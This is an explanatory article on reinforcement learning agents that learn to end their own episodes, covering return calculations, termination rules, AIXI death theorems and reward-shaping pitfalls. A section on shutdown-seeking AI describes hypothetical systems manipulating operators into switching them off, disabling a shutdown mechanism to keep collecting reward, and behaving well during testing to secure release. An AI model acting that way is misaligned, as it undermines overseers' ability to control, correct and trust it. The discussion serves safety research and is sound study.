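# Reinforcement learning agents that deliberately end their own episodes

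## Episodes, termination and the idea of a survival drive

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does with a number, called a reward, so that over many attempts it shifts towards the behaviour that scores best. Programs trained this way usually learn to avoid whatever ends an attempt early, such as a fall or a death in a game, because they receive no more reward once the attempt is over. But some learn to regularly fall over, crash or get themselves killed, because the rewards their designers chose give a higher total for ending early than for continuing. Self-termination is this learned behaviour of bringing about death, or the end of the attempt, because doing so raises the total reward. It also affects how to interpret the more common avoidance of endings, which people sometimes take as a sign of something like a will to live.

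### Rewards and returns

The agent is the program that acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current state, picks an action, and then receives a new state and a reward, which is a single number and may be negative. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions (or to probabilities of actions), and training changes that rule. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to an end state or a time limit.

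Training aims at the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, and so an agent may accept a poor reward now for better ones later. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write the return at step t as

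G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Suppose an agent earns +1 at every step, with γ = 0.9. If the episode ends after three more steps, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If the episode never ends, the return is an infinite sum that converges to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Ending after three steps therefore lowers the agent's return by 7.29.

Most learning methods keep an estimate of each state's value, meaning the return to expect from that state onwards, and correct it at every step rather than waiting for the full return. Each correction moves the estimate towards the sum of the reward just received and the discounted estimate for the next state. Researchers call this bootstrapping because it uses one estimate to correct another. When an episode stops, there is no next state, so the programmer has to decide what number to use instead of that state's estimate, and this decision determines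 how bad an ending is for the learner.

### Four events that pass for death

When people loosely say that an agent "dies", they can mean any of four different events. The table applies the example above to each one. The agent earns +1 a step, the event comes after the third step, and any later play also earns +1 a step.

| Event | Does the learner count reward that comes afterwards? | Return in the example |
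|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | No | 2.71 |
| Cut-off by a time limit | Yes, through an estimate, if the limit is only a convenience of training; no, if the limit belongs to the task | 10 or 2.71 |
| Life loss while the game goes on | Yes, if episodes end only at game over; no, if every lost life ends one | 10 or 2.71 |
| Game over, then a reset | Normally no; yes, if the learner receives no signal that the game ended | 2.71 or 10 |

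A terminal state ends the episode because of what has happened in the task. *Handling Time Limits*, the Farama Foundation's guide to the widely used software library Gymnasium, gives task success, task failure and a robot falling down as examples. The paper *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a terminal state formally as an absorbing state with a reward of 0, so the agent collects nothing more after entering it. This reward is the same whether a robot has reached its goal or fallen over. Termination is therefore not a punishment in itself, and it can be the better option when continuing would bring a negative return.

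A time limit is different, because the episode could have continued. Towers and colleagues call this truncation, and the learner uses its estimate of the last state's value in place of the missing future rewards. They give the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a terminal state, the agent may cross the line on a course that would wreck the car a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is slower and safer. Before version 0.26, the library sent one signal for both events, and code that relied on it wrongly treated running out of time as termination. Separating the two remains current practice. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a newer library, reports them separately, and a sample program in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an empty battery as termination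 and a maximum number of steps as truncation.

An agent can end its own episode only in tasks that can stop before the time limit. According to *Learning to Locomote* (2020), the simulated runner HalfCheetah continues until its limit of 1,000 steps, whereas the walking tasks Ant, Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid also end when the body falls. In some tasks the time limit is part of the problem itself, as in a football match. Pardo and colleagues argue that nothing after such a limit should count, and that the agent should then receive the remaining time as part of its input.

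Many games in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of Atari 2600 games for testing agents, give the player several lives, so the game can continue after the player loses one. In the first benchmark results on the collection, episodes ended only at game over. The developers of the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that reached human-level play on a large fraction of these games in 2015, instead ended training episodes at each lost life, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017).

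The choice affects learning. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) compares the two rules in Breakout and Seaquest. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the agent whose episodes ended with each lost life improved much faster. The other agent reached similar scores about halfway through training, though with far more variation. In Seaquest, which is more complicated, the life-loss rule did better throughout. The paper's explanation is that almost all Atari games give positive rewards, so ending the episode when a life is lost amounts to telling the agent to avoid losing lives at all costs. Self-termination in games requires a situation in which losing a life is the best policy, and the paper calls such a situation difficult to imagine.

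Machado and colleagues nevertheless recommend ending episodes only at game over, partly because the life-loss rule gives the agent game-specific information and partly because earlier work had found that it can hurt performance. *Dopamine* (2018), a research framework from Google, switches the rule off by default. An agent trained with the rule on cannot learn the true consequences of losing a life. Other benchmarks treat a lost life as game over. In *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), a benchmark of Sonic games, losing a life ends the episode and returns the game to its saved starting point.

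When a game ends, it resets and the agent plays again. Ordinary learning rules ignore the new game's rewards when valuing actions in the old one, because they belong to a new episode, even though the agent will soon be scoring again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an Atari agent that loses has not failed from its own perspective, since it just returns to the starting state. Whether that return has any value to the agent depends on whether training counts the rewards that follow it. In the Atari experiments of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent received no signal when it lost a life or finished a game, so its training became one continuous episode despite the resets.

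If the return continues across resets, an agent can gain by ending its episode on purpose. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) let a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations count past game over, but counted the game's own score only within a single game. They predicted that if the score also carried over, an agent could collect a reward near the start, deliberately get a game over and repeat the cycle endlessly.

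### The survival drive and its rival

A survival drive is a preference for continuing to exist that does not depend on future rewards. An agent without this drive will still put off the end of its episode if its rewards are positive, because the end stops the rewards. Putting off the end is therefore not enough to show a survival drive, though observers sometimes infer one from it. They might do so with the program that paused Tetris indefinitely when it was about to lose.

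Some set-ups practically guarantee that agents learn to avoid termination. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) model an outside observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, who may stop the agent when its behaviour becomes too objectionable. Every reward in the model lies between 0 and 1, and the agent receives 0 once the observer has stopped it. Continuing is therefore never worth less than being stopped, and an agent that learns its task well will learn to keep the observer content. Where episodes end can have a similar effect. *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021) warns that an agent whose training episodes end at the first lost life may learn only to avoid dying, at the expense of collecting reward.

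Agents can learn to avoid dying even when the designers have removed both the reward for staying alive and the signal that an episode has ended. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 54 environments, most of them Atari games, and rewarded them only for encountering things they could not yet predict. The researchers wrote that for such an agent "death is just another transition", to be avoided only if it is boring. The agents still avoided dying, because death returned them to the opening of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, it also restored the bricks to their familiar pattern. This explanation is the researchers' interpretation, which could be tested with a game that has a new opening after each death, but it accounts for the avoidance without assuming that the agents preferred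 to exist.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* speculates about a more capable agent that can change its own hardware and software, and predicts that it would abandon its designers' goals and try only to protect its own existence. The natural reading is that the agent protects itself because it has secured a supply of reward that it would lose if it stopped existing. It might be just as troublesome as an agent with a survival drive, but its underlying preference would be for reward rather than survival.

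The two explanations therefore predict the same behaviour when staying alive yields the higher return, but they differ when ending the episode does. In that case, an agent with a strong survival drive should carry on and accept the lower return, while an agent governed by its return should end the episode. People cite self-terminating agents as evidence against a survival drive because the same kind of training teaches agents to avoid death under one set of rewards and to die under another. The argument requires that the agent learned to end the episode and that the learner treated the event as an end, with no later rewards counted. An agent that dies to reach a rewarding restart gives up less than one that counts nothing after death.

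### What "deliberately" means

An agent can be said to end its episode deliberately if the behaviour meets three conditions that an experimenter can check. First, the behaviour is learned, so it becomes more common with training. Second, it gives the agent a higher return than it could otherwise get, as calculated in training, which may differ from the score on the screen. Third, it disappears when the experimenter changes the rewards so that ending the episode no longer raises the return, and then retrains the agent. Retraining is necessary because changing the rewards does not by itself alter a trained policy. Used this way, "deliberately" does not imply that the agent has intentions or any notion of death.

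The last check is the most informative because it changes the supposed cause. If the agent kept falling after falling no longer increased its return, the behavior would need another explanation.

An agent that ends its episodes through incompetence fails these checks. For example, a simulated walker falls early in training because it has not yet learned to stand. Its falls lower the return and become rarer as training proceeds.

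Unstable training is harder to distinguish from deliberate termination, because it can make even a practised agent die. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* gives a small example. Suppose two actions have true values of 2 and 3, and the network estimates them at 0 and 1. The agent picks the better action even though both estimates are wrong. An update then moves the estimates to 2 and 1, which reduces the total error but makes the agent pick the worse action. In Breakout the values of different actions are often nearly equal, so small errors can change the policy a great deal, and the quality of play fluctuates even late in training. If the agent misses the ball after such an update, it gains nothing from the miss. Deaths of this kind should appear in some saved versions of the network and some training runs but not others, whereas deaths that increase the agent's reward should recur.

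An agent may also die because it took a sensible risk. Pardo and colleagues built a task in which a car stuck in a queue can wait, with a 50% chance of moving up one place, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. The only reward is for reaching the exit. When time is short, overtaking is the better choice, and an agent that overtakes will sometimes crash. The agent learns this policy and it raises the return, but the crashes are not self-termination, because the gain does not come from ending the episode.

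Another of their experiments produced something close to a deliberate fall, and shows how easy it is to mistake the cause of such behaviour. They trained an agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a time limit of 300 steps and with the remaining time in its input. The agent learned to hop forward and then throw itself ahead just before the limit, which gained it some distance. The dive was not self-termination, because the time limit ended the episode before the robot would have fallen. A second agent, whose learner counted estimated reward beyond the limit, trained on episodes of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours, without the dive. The comparison does not show that counting later reward removed the dive, because the second agent also did not have the remaining time in its input, and an ordinary agent with neither that input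 nor the change to the learner did not learn the dive either.

A toy problem from the same work separates the factors better. An agent in state A can stay there for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and it loses 1 at every further step. An agent with a clock can learn to wait until the last step and then jump, for a return of 1. If the penalties beyond the time limit counted, with γ = 0.9, the same jump would return 1 − 9 = −8, and staying in A would be better.

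## The theory: when ending an episode earns more

In that toy problem, whether the agent should jump depended on whether the losses after the jump counted towards its return. Deciding whether to end an episode similarly means comparing what the agent gets by ending it with the best it can get by continuing.

### The break-even rule

Let C(s) be the highest return the agent can expect if it continues from state s, and let E be the value of ending the episode there. An agent that maximises its return ends the episode when

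C(s) < E

and continues when C(s) is larger. If the two are equal, it has no reason to prefer either. E is zero unless the designer attaches a reward or a penalty to the ending, so in the ordinary case an agent should end its episode whenever even the best available future has a negative return.

C(s) covers every way of continuing, including carrying on for a while and ending later, so losses in the near future are not enough to make ending worthwhile. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent must take ten steps, each with a penalty of 0.3, to reach a prize on the eleventh. After discounting, the penalties add up to about 2.9. A prize of 10 is worth about 9.0, so continuing returns about +6 and the agent should go on. If the prize is 3, it is worth only about 2.7, which is less than the penalties, so the agent does better to end at once.

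The rule describes the best policy, but a trained agent acts on estimates. An agent that has never reached the prize will estimate C(s) from the costs alone, so it may learn to end the episode early even when the prize is 10. It would then fail one of the tests for deliberate self-termination, because it could have earned a higher return by continuing.

### An escape case

In an escape case, the agent ends the episode to stop losses that it would otherwise keep taking. Consider a simulated walker that loses 0.3 at every step as a charge for the effort of its motors, which designers call a control cost, and gains nothing for walking. An episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the walker falls, which takes it 10 steps. A constant reward r over T steps gives a return of

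r(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the walker's total penalty is about ten times as large if it stays up as if it falls. The table also gives the returns with an alive bonus, a fixed reward for each step on which the walker has not fallen.

| Alive bonus | Net reward per step | Return from staying up for 1,000 steps | Return from falling after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | −30 | −2.9 |
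| 0.2 | −0.1 | −10 | −1.0 |
| 1 | +0.7 | +70 | +6.7 |

Staying up earns more than falling once the bonus passes 0.3, because steps then no longer lose reward. A bonus of 1 therefore makes staying up the better policy, while a bonus of 0.2 reduces the loss on each step but doesn't eliminate it, so the walker should still fall.

A designer might instead penalize the walker for falling, which lowers E. A penalty of 10 would bring the return from falling down to about −12, still better than −30. The penalty has to exceed 0.3/(1 − γ), the discounted loss from staying up forever, which is 30 in this example. Keeping an agent upright takes a larger penalty when it gives more weight to the distant future. With γ = 0.9 the threshold is only 3, so a penalty of 10 would work.

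Escape also requires that the agent has no way to continue with only a small penalty. If the walker could stand still for a penalty of 0.02 a step, it would lose about 2.0 over 1,000 steps, less than the 2.9 it loses while falling, so it should stand. At 0.05 a step, it would lose about 5.0 by standing, and falling would be better again.

### Why adding a constant can reverse behaviour

The alive bonus adds the same number to every reward, and in an endless task such a change would have no effect on the best policy. Adding a constant c to every reward there adds

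c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

to the return of every policy from every state. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, all returns rise by 100 and their order stays the same. Some learning methods for endless tasks make use of this freedom by subtracting the average reward from every reward, which can speed up learning.

When episodes can end, the extra reward stops when they do, so longer episodes collect more of it. The bonus of 1 adds about 100 to the return from staying up for 1,000 steps but only about 9.6 to the return from falling after 10. Behaviour reverses because the bonus raises the value of continuing and leaves the value of ending at zero. If the bonus continued at every step forever after the fall, both returns would rise by 100 and the walker would fall as before.

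Adding a constant to every reward can also make an agent put off an ending that its designer wants. Designers often teach an agent to leave a maze by giving it a reward of −1 for every step inside. Without discounting, leaving after 20 steps returns −20 and leaving after 100 returns −100, so the agent learns to leave quickly. If a programmer adds 2 to every reward, the same two episodes return +20 and +100, and the agent does best by staying in the maze until time runs out. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number has no such effect, because the zero reward that follows an ending is still zero after multiplication.

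*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which changes to the rewards are certain to preserve the best policy. The question came from reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide an agent while it learns. Shaping can go wrong even when the agent doesn't end its episodes early. In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for riding towards its goal but not penalised for riding away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

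The remedy is to give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to add to each move from s to s′ the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that circles back to where it began then gains nothing overall from the extra rewards. In Klassen's version of the proof, the extra rewards lower the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* states that, without more knowledge of the task, any other change except rescaling or shifting all the rewards together may make the learned policy worse.

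A constant shift looks like a safe change under this theorem. If Φ has the same value k in every state, F is always γk − k, which is a constant. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found where the guarantee fails. For an episode that starts in state s₀ and ends after N steps in state s_N, the extra rewards change the return by

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot affect Φ(s₀), because it does not choose where it starts. But it can affect the other term, because its actions affect when and where the episode ends. In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two terminal states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With the extra rewards, the first state becomes the better choice whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1.

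Grześ's solution is to set the potential of the state where an episode stops to zero. For the walker, an alive bonus of 1 corresponds to a potential of −100 in every state. If the potential drops to zero at the fall, the last step adds 100 instead of 1, which exactly makes up for the bonuses the walker will miss. Every episode then gains 100 in total, however long it lasts, so the walker still does best by falling. The alive bonus keeps the walker up only because it violates Grześ's condition and so changes the best policy.

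Researchers still treat such accidents as a practical problem. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that a badly designed reward function can inadvertently change which policy is best, and calls the potential-based method a significant breakthrough.

### Restart and payout cases

In a restart case, the agent dies because death returns it to a place where it can collect more reward. Suppose an agent can collect 100 points in the first 60 steps of a game, but only 1 point a step after that. If it dies, the game returns it to the start and restores the 100 points. After collecting them, the agent can keep playing for 1 point a step, or repeatedly die and replay the opening for an average of about 1.7 points a step.

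With γ = 0.99, playing on is worth 100. If the learner counts rewards after death, dying and replaying is worth

100γ⁵⁹/(1 − γ⁶⁰) ≈ 122

and the agent should die. If the learner treats death as a terminal state, dying is worth nothing and the agent should play on. The rewards in the game are the same in both cases.

Unlike a restart case, where the learner must count rewards past death, an escape case like the walker's requires it to stop counting there. If the walker's learner counted rewards after the fall, and the walker got up and lost 0.3 a step again, its return would be −30 whether it fell or not.

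Restarting also requires a high discount factor, because the agent gives up points now for a larger sum later. In this example, dying is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.984. With γ = 0.9, playing on is worth 10 and replaying only 0.2. The walker without a bonus, by contrast, should fall at any discount factor above zero, since each further step adds another loss.

Restarting can earn an agent more even if it doesn't count rewards beyond game over. If episodes end only at game over, a single spare life can be enough. An agent that dies once, collects the 100 points again and then plays on has a return of about 110, compared with 100 if it plays on at once.

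The cycle of deliberate game overs that Burda and colleagues predicted is a restart case in which the whole episode begins again. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) examines tasks of this type, where rewards after a reset still matter, including tasks in which the agent controls the reset. The researchers write that these tasks are common in real applications, but that how modern learning algorithms behave in them remains underexplored.

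In a payout case, death brings points or some other gain. Imagine a game in which ramming an enemy earns 50 points but destroys the player, who otherwise earns 1 point a step. If rewards after death don't count, ramming returns 50 and playing on returns 100, so the agent should ram only when the rest of the game is worth less than 50, for example shortly before a final time limit. If the player instead comes back after 20 steps without points and then carries on as before, ramming once returns about 131. A payout can thus make death worthwhile whether or not later rewards count, but it must be much larger when they don't.

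The next table shows the three examples with γ = 0.99, assuming that the walker faces the same penalties after getting up from a fall and that the player rams only once.

| Case | Return from staying alive | Return from dying if value stops at death | Return from dying if value continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape: the walker without a bonus | −30 | −2.9 | −30 |
| Restart: replaying the 100 points | 100 | 0 | 122 |
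| Payout: ramming for 50 points | 100 | 50 | 131 |

### Death in the theory of ideal agents

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a version of the escape result for idealised agents. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any environment a computer program could simulate. AIXI predicts its next observation and reward by considering all such environments, giving more weight to simpler ones.

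The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, forming what mathematicians call a semimeasure. The total can fall short because some programs stop producing output, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, meaning that it perceives nothing more and takes no more actions. If an agent gives one percept a probability of 0.6 and the only other possible percept a probability of 0.3, it has a 0.1 chance of dying at that step.

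Their Theorem 5 connects this definition with the terminal states of ordinary reinforcement learning. It compares an environment that has missing probability with a second one in which that probability leads to a death state, where the agent stays forever and always receives a reward of 0. The theorem shows that every policy has the same value in both environments. To prove it, the researchers write the value as a probability-weighted sum over possible futures. The second environment adds only futures that pass into the death state, and their rewards after death are all zero, so the sum does not change.

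If both percepts in the example lead to futures worth 10, the agent's prospects are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the risk of death lowers their value by 1. If both futures are worth −10 instead, the same risk raises the value of its prospects from −10 to −9. The agent acts as if death were worth zero, although no one programmed that value into it.

Martin and colleagues then consider an agent called AIμ, which knows its true environment from the start. They assume that it always has at least one action with a nonzero value. An action that leads to certain death has a value of exactly zero, because every future after it has a probability of zero.

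- Theorem 7 applies when no reward is negative. Some action has a value other than zero, and without negative rewards that value must be positive. It is higher than the value of the fatal action, so the agent does not take the fatal action.
- Theorem 8 applies when all rewards are negative. Every action that leaves the agent some chance of surviving then has a negative value. The fatal action, at zero, is the best available, and the agent takes it.

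Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. Martin and colleagues compare rewards between 0 and 1, where death is the worst possible outcome, with rewards between −1 and 0, where it is the best. The proof for the second range (Theorem 8) requires every reward to be below zero. If the agent could earn exactly zero forever, staying alive would be as good as dying.

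The researchers call the effect surprising because shifting the rewards does not change behaviour when the probabilities add up to 1. A designer can remove the effect by adding an explicit death state whose reward shifts along with the others, just as paying the walker after its fall would cancel the alive bonus's effect. The theorems don't cover rewards of mixed sign or actions that carry only a risk of death. Those cases require calculating the value of continuing, as in the break-even rule.

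No computer can run AIXI, and Martin and colleagues warn that the agents people build may behave differently. Theorems 7 and 8 also don't cover learning, because AIμ already knows which actions are fatal. AIXI has to learn this. The researchers found that as AIXI continues to survive, its estimate of the chance of dying on its actual course of action falls towards zero, even if the true chance stays high, because the only evidence that could correct the estimate is its own death, which it cannot learn from.

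Suppose an agent thinks its world is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% chance of death at every step. If it survives 20 steps, the probability it gives to the dangerous world falls from 50% to about 11%. The agent may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

AIXI is a poor guide to how trained agents come to end their episodes, because it has only one life and can never have evidence from its own death. A simulated walker can fall thousands of times, and the training program adjusts the same policy after each fall. For both agents, though, an ending worth zero is better than a future with negative total reward.

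### Proposals for agents that seek shutdown

Martin and colleagues suggest that the range of rewards might serve as a safety device. Some researchers have proposed tripwires, mechanisms that shut down an AI system when it violates a condition, but a sufficiently intelligent system might find a way round any condition its designers wrote down. Under the proposal, an agent with negative rewards would need no such condition, because it would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. The researchers call the idea tentative. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. The theorems do not imply that the agent would prefer a harmless way of dying to a destructive one.

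*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI system a single final goal, to be shut down, and placing barriers to shutdown that its operators remove once it has done useful work. In one example, the shutdown button is in a safe protected by cryptographic codes. A system that cannot hack has to earn access to the button by completing tasks. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, which alerts its operators to the new ability.

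To train such a system, Goldstein and Robinson suggest giving it a large reward whenever it presses a shutdown button, which makes this a payout case. They note that the system might come to value pressing the button more than shutting down, and disable the shutdown mechanism so it could keep pressing. As a possible remedy, they point to Martin and colleagues' systematically negative rewards, which would replace the payout with an escape. The system would no longer have an incentive to press the button repeatedly, but it would lose reward for as long as its operators kept it working, and so would have a reason to end the episode as quickly as possible.

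Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. They also expect a system that seeks shutdown to do less afterwards to make sure it has succeeded. A system told to make 1,000 paperclips might keep checking and making more in case it had miscounted, whereas a system that has shut down can do nothing more. This advantage depends on what the system takes shutdown to mean. A system that sought only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop people from disabling it permanently. One that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world to be sure that none was left running.

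The main objection, which Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that a shutdown-seeking system would manipulate people into turning it off. It might behave so badly or alarmingly that its operators shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson distinguish two ways this could defeat the proposal. The manipulation might harm people, or the operators might have to shut the system down so often that it would be of little use.

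They reply that designers can recover from such a failure. If a system meant to produce pictures of cute animals starts producing disturbing ones to get itself turned off, its operators can shut it down and change the next version so that misbehaviour is less rewarding. For instance, they might gradually reduce its computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone but is still on. Designers could also use shutdown-seeking systems only during development and give publicly released systems other goals. Goldstein and Robinson accept that the released systems would then lack the tripwire.

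The reply is persuasive for a system whose first attempts at manipulation are mild enough for people to notice and correct. It is weaker for a very capable system, which might do serious harm on its first attempt. Goldstein and Robinson accept that there may be no suitable barriers for superintelligent systems, though they doubt that anyone could easily show this. They also say that their approach does little against a dangerous system that behaves well during testing in order to be released.

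Soares and colleagues preferred a system that is indifferent to whether people shut it down. Under the break-even rule, an agent is indifferent only when C(s) and E are exactly equal, so a small change to either gives it a reason to seek or resist the ending. Goldstein and Robinson think that training a system to balance its goals so precisely would be much harder than rewarding it for shutting down. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems, which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent a shutdown button being pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

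## Simulated balancing and walking: falling to stop the costs

The walker that falls to stop its motor costs was an invented example, but the same effect appears in calculations for a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod on a pivot that tips over unless a motor balances it. Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) studied this pendulum in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*.

### Hanging still and falling on purpose

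The pendulum pays a cost at every step and earns no reward. Its total cost over an episode of T steps is

C = Σ (α_t² + wτ_t²)

Here α_t is the rod's tilt from upright in radians, τ_t is the torque (the motor's turning force), and w is the weight given to effort. The researchers used w = 1 except when studying its effect. Minimising C is the same as maximising a return in which every reward is zero or negative.

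The motor follows a simple rule:

τ_t = θα_t

Training only has to find one number, θ, which is negative if the motor pushes the rod back towards upright and positive if it pushes the rod further over. Hämäläinen and colleagues could therefore plot the cost for a range of θ values, averaged over 10 episodes with different starting tilts, and see every solution that training might reach.

The best value is about −0.1. In the simulation, gravity tips the rod with a strength of 0.0981 sin α, so a torque of −0.1α almost exactly cancels it at small tilts.

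There is also a false optimum near 0, a value that does better than those around it but worse than the true optimum. There the motor does almost nothing and the rod hangs down, so the cost for tilt is high but the cost for effort is low. When the researchers raised w, the difference in cost between the two optima shrank relative to the values around them, which makes a search more likely to settle on the false one. The equivalent for a simulated humanoid is to lie on the ground. The researchers remark that people who have worked with humanoids probably know how easily too large an effort cost produces this behaviour.

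An agent that leaves its pendulum hanging motionless does not end the episode, so it keeps incurring the tilt penalty until the time limit. It would gain nothing from leaving the pendulum there if effort carried no penalty.

The researchers then ended each episode when the tilt passed 2.0 radians, or about 115 degrees. The false optimum near 0 disappeared because the rod could no longer reach its hanging position. But another appeared near 0.5, where the motor drives the rod past the limit and so stops the costs.

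The table shows how this happens for a rod that starts at rest. The study does not list these figures, but they follow from its equations with w = 1 and a limit of 200 steps.

| Controller | Total cost from a starting tilt of 0.5 | Total cost from a starting tilt of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Balance (θ = −0.1) | 27 over 200 steps | 380 over 200 steps |
| Do nothing (θ = 0) | 82 over 70 steps | 57 over 15 steps |
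| Push over (θ = 0.5) | 40 over 27 steps | 19 over 4 steps |

From a tilt of 0.5, balancing has the lowest cost of the three. But if an agent started with θ near 0.5 and changed it in small steps, its costs would rise as θ approached 0, so it would probably stay where it was and keep pushing the rod over. This agent fails one of the tests for deliberate self-termination because it could get a higher return by balancing. From a tilt of 1.9, pushing the rod over has a far lower cost than balancing it with this controller, so ending the episode is the better choice under the break-even rule.

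The false optimum near 0.5 appears in a calculated cost curve; Hämäläinen and colleagues did not report training a pendulum that learned to fall. They did train a simulated humanoid with 16 joints, and ended its episodes when any part of its body except the feet touched the ground. Termination removed false optima there too, both when a program planned a fixed sequence of movements and when a neural network learned to control the body.

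They reported no humanoid that fell on purpose, but their method could have missed one, because the network had more than 2 million parameters and each plot of its performance covered only two random directions. They showed that such plots can hide false optima, although the problems that do appear are real.

### Ways to remove the incentive

Hämäläinen and colleagues argue that earlier work had not warned clearly enough about combining termination with negative rewards. They describe three remedies.

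The first is a termination penalty, an extra cost on the step that ends the episode. For the pendulum that starts at a tilt of 1.9, the total cost of balancing is 361 higher than that of pushing the rod over, so balancing is the better choice only if the penalty exceeds 361. The required penalty depends on the episode length, the starting position and the other costs, so the designer may have to adjust it whenever one of these changes.

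The second is an alive bonus, which also needs tuning. In the same example, a bonus of more than about 1.84 a step would make balancing better than falling, because the pendulum collects it for 200 steps if it balances and for at most 4 if it falls.

The third remedy turns the costs into positive rewards. Hämäläinen and colleagues replace the cost at each step with

e^(−α²) + we^(−τ²)

An upright rod earns 1 from the first term, a rod with a tilt of 1 earns 0.37, and one with a tilt of 2 earns 0.02. The reward falls as the tilt grows but never drops below zero, so the agent can't increase its total reward by ending the episode, and the designer doesn't have to find the right bonus or penalty. Termination is still useful, because a pendulum that hangs with its motor off would otherwise earn the full reward for saving effort at every step. Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest combining positive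 rewards with termination as a default.

The conversion has drawbacks because it changes the task as well as the sign of the rewards. A squared cost penalizes a large error heavily even if it lasts only one step, but the converted reward can lose no more than 1 for the tilt on that step. An agent might therefore do well on some terms and neglect others. In tests averaged over 10 runs, the search also approached the correct solution more slowly with rewards than with costs.

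Legged_gym, a software package for training walking robots, offers another remedy, a setting that replaces a step's total reward with zero if it is negative. A robot that would have received −0.3 receives 0 instead, the same as it would get after falling. It no longer gains by falling, and any chance of a positive reward later gives it a reason to stay up. But the agent can't tell a slightly bad step from a very bad one, since −0.3 and −3 both become 0. Early in training, when almost everything a robot does may earn a negative total, it could get little guidance on how to improve.

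### Early termination as a punishment

When rewards are positive, ending the episode on a fall deprives the agent of the rewards it could have earned by staying upright. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues relied on this in *DeepMimic* (2018) to train simulated characters to copy recordings of people walking, kicking and turning somersaults.

At each step, a character earned reward for matching the recorded joint angles, joint speeds, positions of the hands and feet, and centre of mass. Each of these terms is an exponential like the pendulum's, with a maximum of 1, and their weights add up to 1, so the imitation reward always lies between 0 and 1. Episodes lasted up to 20 seconds, with 30 decisions a second, but ended early if a part of the body such as the torso or head touched the ground. The character then received no reward for the rest of the episode. A character that copied the recording perfectly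 for two seconds and then fell would collect 60 of a possible 600 points, before discounting.

Peng and colleagues compared characters trained with and without this rule, and switched the rule off when scoring them. A score of 1 is the highest possible return.

| Skill | With early termination | Without early termination |
|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.358 |
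| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 |

Without the rule, characters could fall over and mime the movement while lying on the ground. Like the hanging pendulum, they stayed down for the rest of the episode, but they did so to collect some of the imitation reward rather than to save effort.

Peng and colleagues give two reasons why early termination helps. It penalizes falling, and it prevents the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground. Their comparison cannot separate the two effects, because removing the rule removes both. Most of the scores come from a single training run, though they saw consistent behaviour across several.

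### Bonuses and control costs in practice

The standard walking tasks in the Gymnasium library combine an alive bonus with a control cost. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the documentation for the one-legged robot, the reward at each step is

alive bonus + forward speed − control cost

By default, the episode ends when the torso drops to a height of 0.7 or leans by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. The bonus is 1 a step. The control cost is 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques. The robot has three motors with torques between −1 and 1, so this cost is at most 0.003 a step. A hopper that stays in one place therefore receives at least 0.997 a step, and falling would lower its total reward.

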